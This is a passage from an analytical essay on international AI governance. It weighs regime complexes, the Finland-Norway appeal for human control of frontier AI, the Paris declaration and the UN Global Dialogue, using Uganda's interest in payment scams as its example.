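The Carnegie Endowment suggests that governments could rate countries on AI as the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does on finance, to discourage companies from operating where standards are low. This might work against a small country that advertised itself as a refuge from testing rules, but it would be much harder to use against the United States, where many of the leading developers are based. Uganda would also be more likely to be listed as having low standards than to help write the criteria.

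### Dividing the work

Governments could keep both clubs and universal bodies and give them different tasks, instead of gradually turning a club into a universal body. The Carnegie Endowment proposes such an arrangement, known as a regime complex, organised around four functions: scientific understanding, common standards, wider access to AI and collective security. Countries would discuss some subjects in universal bodies and others in small coalitions. For example, the G7 could treat UN standards as a minimum, adopt stricter ones for itself and check whether its members applied its code of conduct.

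Roberts and colleagues also preferred to strengthen and coordinate existing institutions, because they thought competition between states made a powerful central body unrealistic. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, compare their preferred system to the internet, a "network of networks" in which information can take another route if one connection fails. They accept some duplication because it makes the system more resilient and helps people find out which efforts work.

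Under this design, Uganda would send its evidence on payment scams to the Scientific Panel, which could include it in a yearly report. Governments at the Global Dialogue might then agree on a broad aim, such as testing safeguards in every market where a company offers its model. The international network of testing institutes would design a test for that aim. Parts of this arrangement already exist. In 2025 the network compared the safety of models in ten languages, including Swahili, and Kenya is one of its members.

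This arrangement is weakest where one body hands work to the next. Each body chooses its own work, so the network could ignore the Panel's finding without breaking any rule. The comparison with the internet also fails here, because routers redirect data automatically, whereas someone has to take a neglected political concern to another forum. Uganda may not have enough diplomats to do that. The Carnegie Endowment acknowledges that a regime complex without a coordinator can leave gaps, duplicate work and make forum shopping easier for dissatisfied states.

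Some overlap between the bodies would make the handovers more reliable. For instance, the Panel could have a standing right to propose tests, with the network required to reply within three months. The network could still refuse, but Uganda would at least know whether anyone had considered its request.

The bodies would also need rules on what to share. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, publishes the results of its safety audits but keeps the results of security audits confidential among its member states. An AI network could publish its test methods and general results, and give details of an unrepaired weakness only to those who can fix it. This would protect the public from copycat attacks, but governments outside the small group would have to trust the general results without seeing those details.

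Kerry and colleagues expect the deepest cooperation to develop among allies, since broader groups have less in common. It therefore matters which tasks the small group takes on. If it decides what counts as a serious incident, it takes over part of the agenda meant for the universal body. For example, a threshold based on damage in dollars could exclude thousands of small thefts from Ugandan phone accounts but include one theft from a large bank.

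### The appeal by Finland and Norway

Governments can form a coalition around a text without an existing organisation. On 21 September 2026, during the General Assembly's annual meetings in New York, Finland and Norway launched an appeal to keep AI under human control. The President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 signatories: the president of the European Commission and leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries, including both the president and the prime minister of Finland. Canada, Germany and Australia signed, as did at least five members of the G77 (Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates).

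Other leaders could still sign the text. Four days later, Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) counted 26 countries that had joined. They included France, which joined on 23 September, the day of its Security Council meeting, but not the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Italy or Poland. The Commission president's signature did not commit every EU country.

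The appeal asks for different things from companies, governments and UN members. Seven weeks later, the Paris declaration on frontier models named it among the efforts that had prepared the ground. Comparing the two texts shows which demands had made progress:

| Demand in the September appeal | Closest passage in the November declaration |
|---|---|
| Companies: mandatory testing before release, and independent evaluators with enough access | Developers follow standards that national authorities set or recognise, and support independent evaluation "where appropriate" |
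| Governments: common standards, shared reporting of serious incidents, and access to expertise in every region | A common framework for evaluation, a public collection of non-sensitive results, and stronger incident reporting |
| UN members: explore an international institution to set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds | None |

The declaration is more detailed than the appeal in some places. According to the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promised to have ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during internal tests, so this promise covers a danger that testing before release might miss. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers and agreed to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents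 would help.

The Paris declaration left out the appeal's proposed international institution, the part that would have connected the coalition most directly with the UN. Companies signed the declaration but not the appeal, which may have contributed to the omission, though governments that had not backed the appeal also signed in Paris. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the declaration was too weak.

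The Dutch government's list has nine governments, including Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Six of the nine governments had also backed the appeal by late September. Google, Meta and xAI are not on the list.

Norway has continued the work in smaller groups. It will make frontier AI safety its main focus when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). On 12 November it agreed with Britain to explore closer cooperation on AI, which could include sharing good practice in testing and evaluation. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) creates no legal obligations. It is progress on the same subject as the appeal, but it does not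 mention the appeal and may not have resulted from it.

Uganda could have joined this coalition more easily than any club, because a leader only had to endorse the text. Adding payment scams to the text would have been harder, because the appeal has no secretariat, regular meeting or procedure for amendments. Uganda would have had to persuade Finland and Norway before they launched it, or persuade the hosts of the next declaration. However, an informal coalition has no mandate limiting what it discusses. Military uses are outside the Global Dialogue's mandate, but Perspektif reports that Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, mentioned AI-guided weapons in an interview about the appeal.

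The appeal's main weakness is the absence of the United States and China, which The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) also describes as a threat to its effectiveness. The signatories have at most the remaining 10% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. They could still require tests before a company sells a model in their markets, and the EU's market is large enough for this to matter. Such a requirement would do much less about models that a company uses only internally.

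### The UN as coordinator

The phrase "Dialogue of Dialogues" suggests a modest role for the UN. The OECD, the G7, the AI summits and regional organisations would compare their work at the Global Dialogue, without the UN taking any of it over. The Global Dialogue would be Uganda's easiest way to join these discussions, because Uganda has a seat there by right and could raise payment scams under the topics of capacity gaps, safety or human rights.

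Two meetings in 2027 could establish such a role:

| Meeting | What governments can do | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Second Global Dialogue, New York, 3–4 May | Reach "common understandings" on priority areas, and invite other forums to present their work | Adopt binding rules, or give orders to the G7 or the OECD |
| Review of the Global Digital Compact, September | Agree on new aims, and support extending or changing the UN's work on AI | Impose legal duties on companies, or force a club to admit members |

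The May session will be of little use to Uganda without a follow-up. If governments agree to make AI-enabled fraud a priority and ask other forums what they are doing about it, there may be no meeting in 2028 to hear the answers, because the General Assembly has not yet provided for a third session. The September review is a natural opportunity to extend the Dialogue. Governments could also use it to revive the idea of an international institution, though the close vote on Russia's draft in November suggests that even a text about the UN's existing AI bodies can divide them.

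Two days is also very little time for this. If 50 international AI initiatives each presented for ten minutes, they would use more than eight of the roughly twelve hours available before any government spoke. Most forums would have to report in writing beforehand, which would leave time to discuss the gaps between them.

A common reporting form would help, because forums might otherwise submit publicity material. The Carnegie Endowment proposes something similar for countries, which would report their AI regulations to an international clearinghouse, possibly at the International Telecommunication Union, much as they report subsidies to the World Trade Organization. For forums, the most useful questions would be which risks outsiders had asked them to discuss, what they had decided and why.

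The UN could collect these reports but could not compel anyone to send them. The United States could tell the Dialogue that the G7's work is outside its remit, and other G7 members might stay silent rather than argue with Washington. Coordination would then cover the forums that already cooperate with the UN but miss those that most need scrutiny.

### Limiting a two-level order

All four designs can be criticised for preserving a two-level order, in which a few countries make the important decisions and the rest are only consulted. The FATF's history supports this criticism. It brought in the first countries under a scheme for guests from its regional bodies, the Cayman Islands and Senegal, in October 2024, 35 years after it was founded. Membership also has advantages beyond a vote. In 2016 assessors gave the United States the lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies, but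 the country has never been on the grey list. Listing depends on a country's overall results, so this does not prove favouritism, but smaller countries could understandably suspect it.

Supporters can reply that the alternative may be a small group with no duties to outsiders, and that the right rules would narrow the gap. Reporting duties are probably the easiest to introduce. The Carnegie Endowment points to the UN's Universal Periodic Review, in which countries assess one another's human rights records, and thinks self-reporting and peer review could work for AI even among governments with very different values. If clubs had to answer written requests from non-members, refusals would also be recorded, and researchers could see some of the nondecisions that would otherwise stay hidden.

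Giving non-members seats would increase their influence by an amount that depends on the number of seats and the voting rule. Suppose a testing group has eight members, gives non-members full votes and decides by a two-thirds majority. With four extra seats, a decision needs eight of twelve votes, so the original members can still decide everything without the newcomers. With five, it needs nine of thirteen, so the original members need at least one newcomer's vote. Under a two-thirds rule, newcomers can block a decision that all the original members support only if they have more than half as many seats as the original members.

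Fewer seats may be enough for agenda-setting. The group could let any two non-members put a risk on the agenda without a vote, while only countries that can protect secret test results would make decisions about them. This would not make a developer run the test that Uganda wants, but the countries where developers are based would have to discuss it. Those countries would give up little, so they might accept this more readily than an equal vote on everything.

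An agreed route to membership would be harder to obtain. GPAI publishes its conditions, but any existing member can block a candidate that meets them all. A more dependable route would set a deadline for decisions, require written reasons for a refusal and let a large majority admit a country over one objection. It would also need conditions that poorer countries can meet, perhaps by waiving annual fees such as GPAI's or helping them train evaluators. Founders that joined a club partly to keep rivals out may reject such a route. They could still accept it for incident reporting, where they need information from as many countries as possible, and keep stricter entry rules for work on dangerous capabilities.
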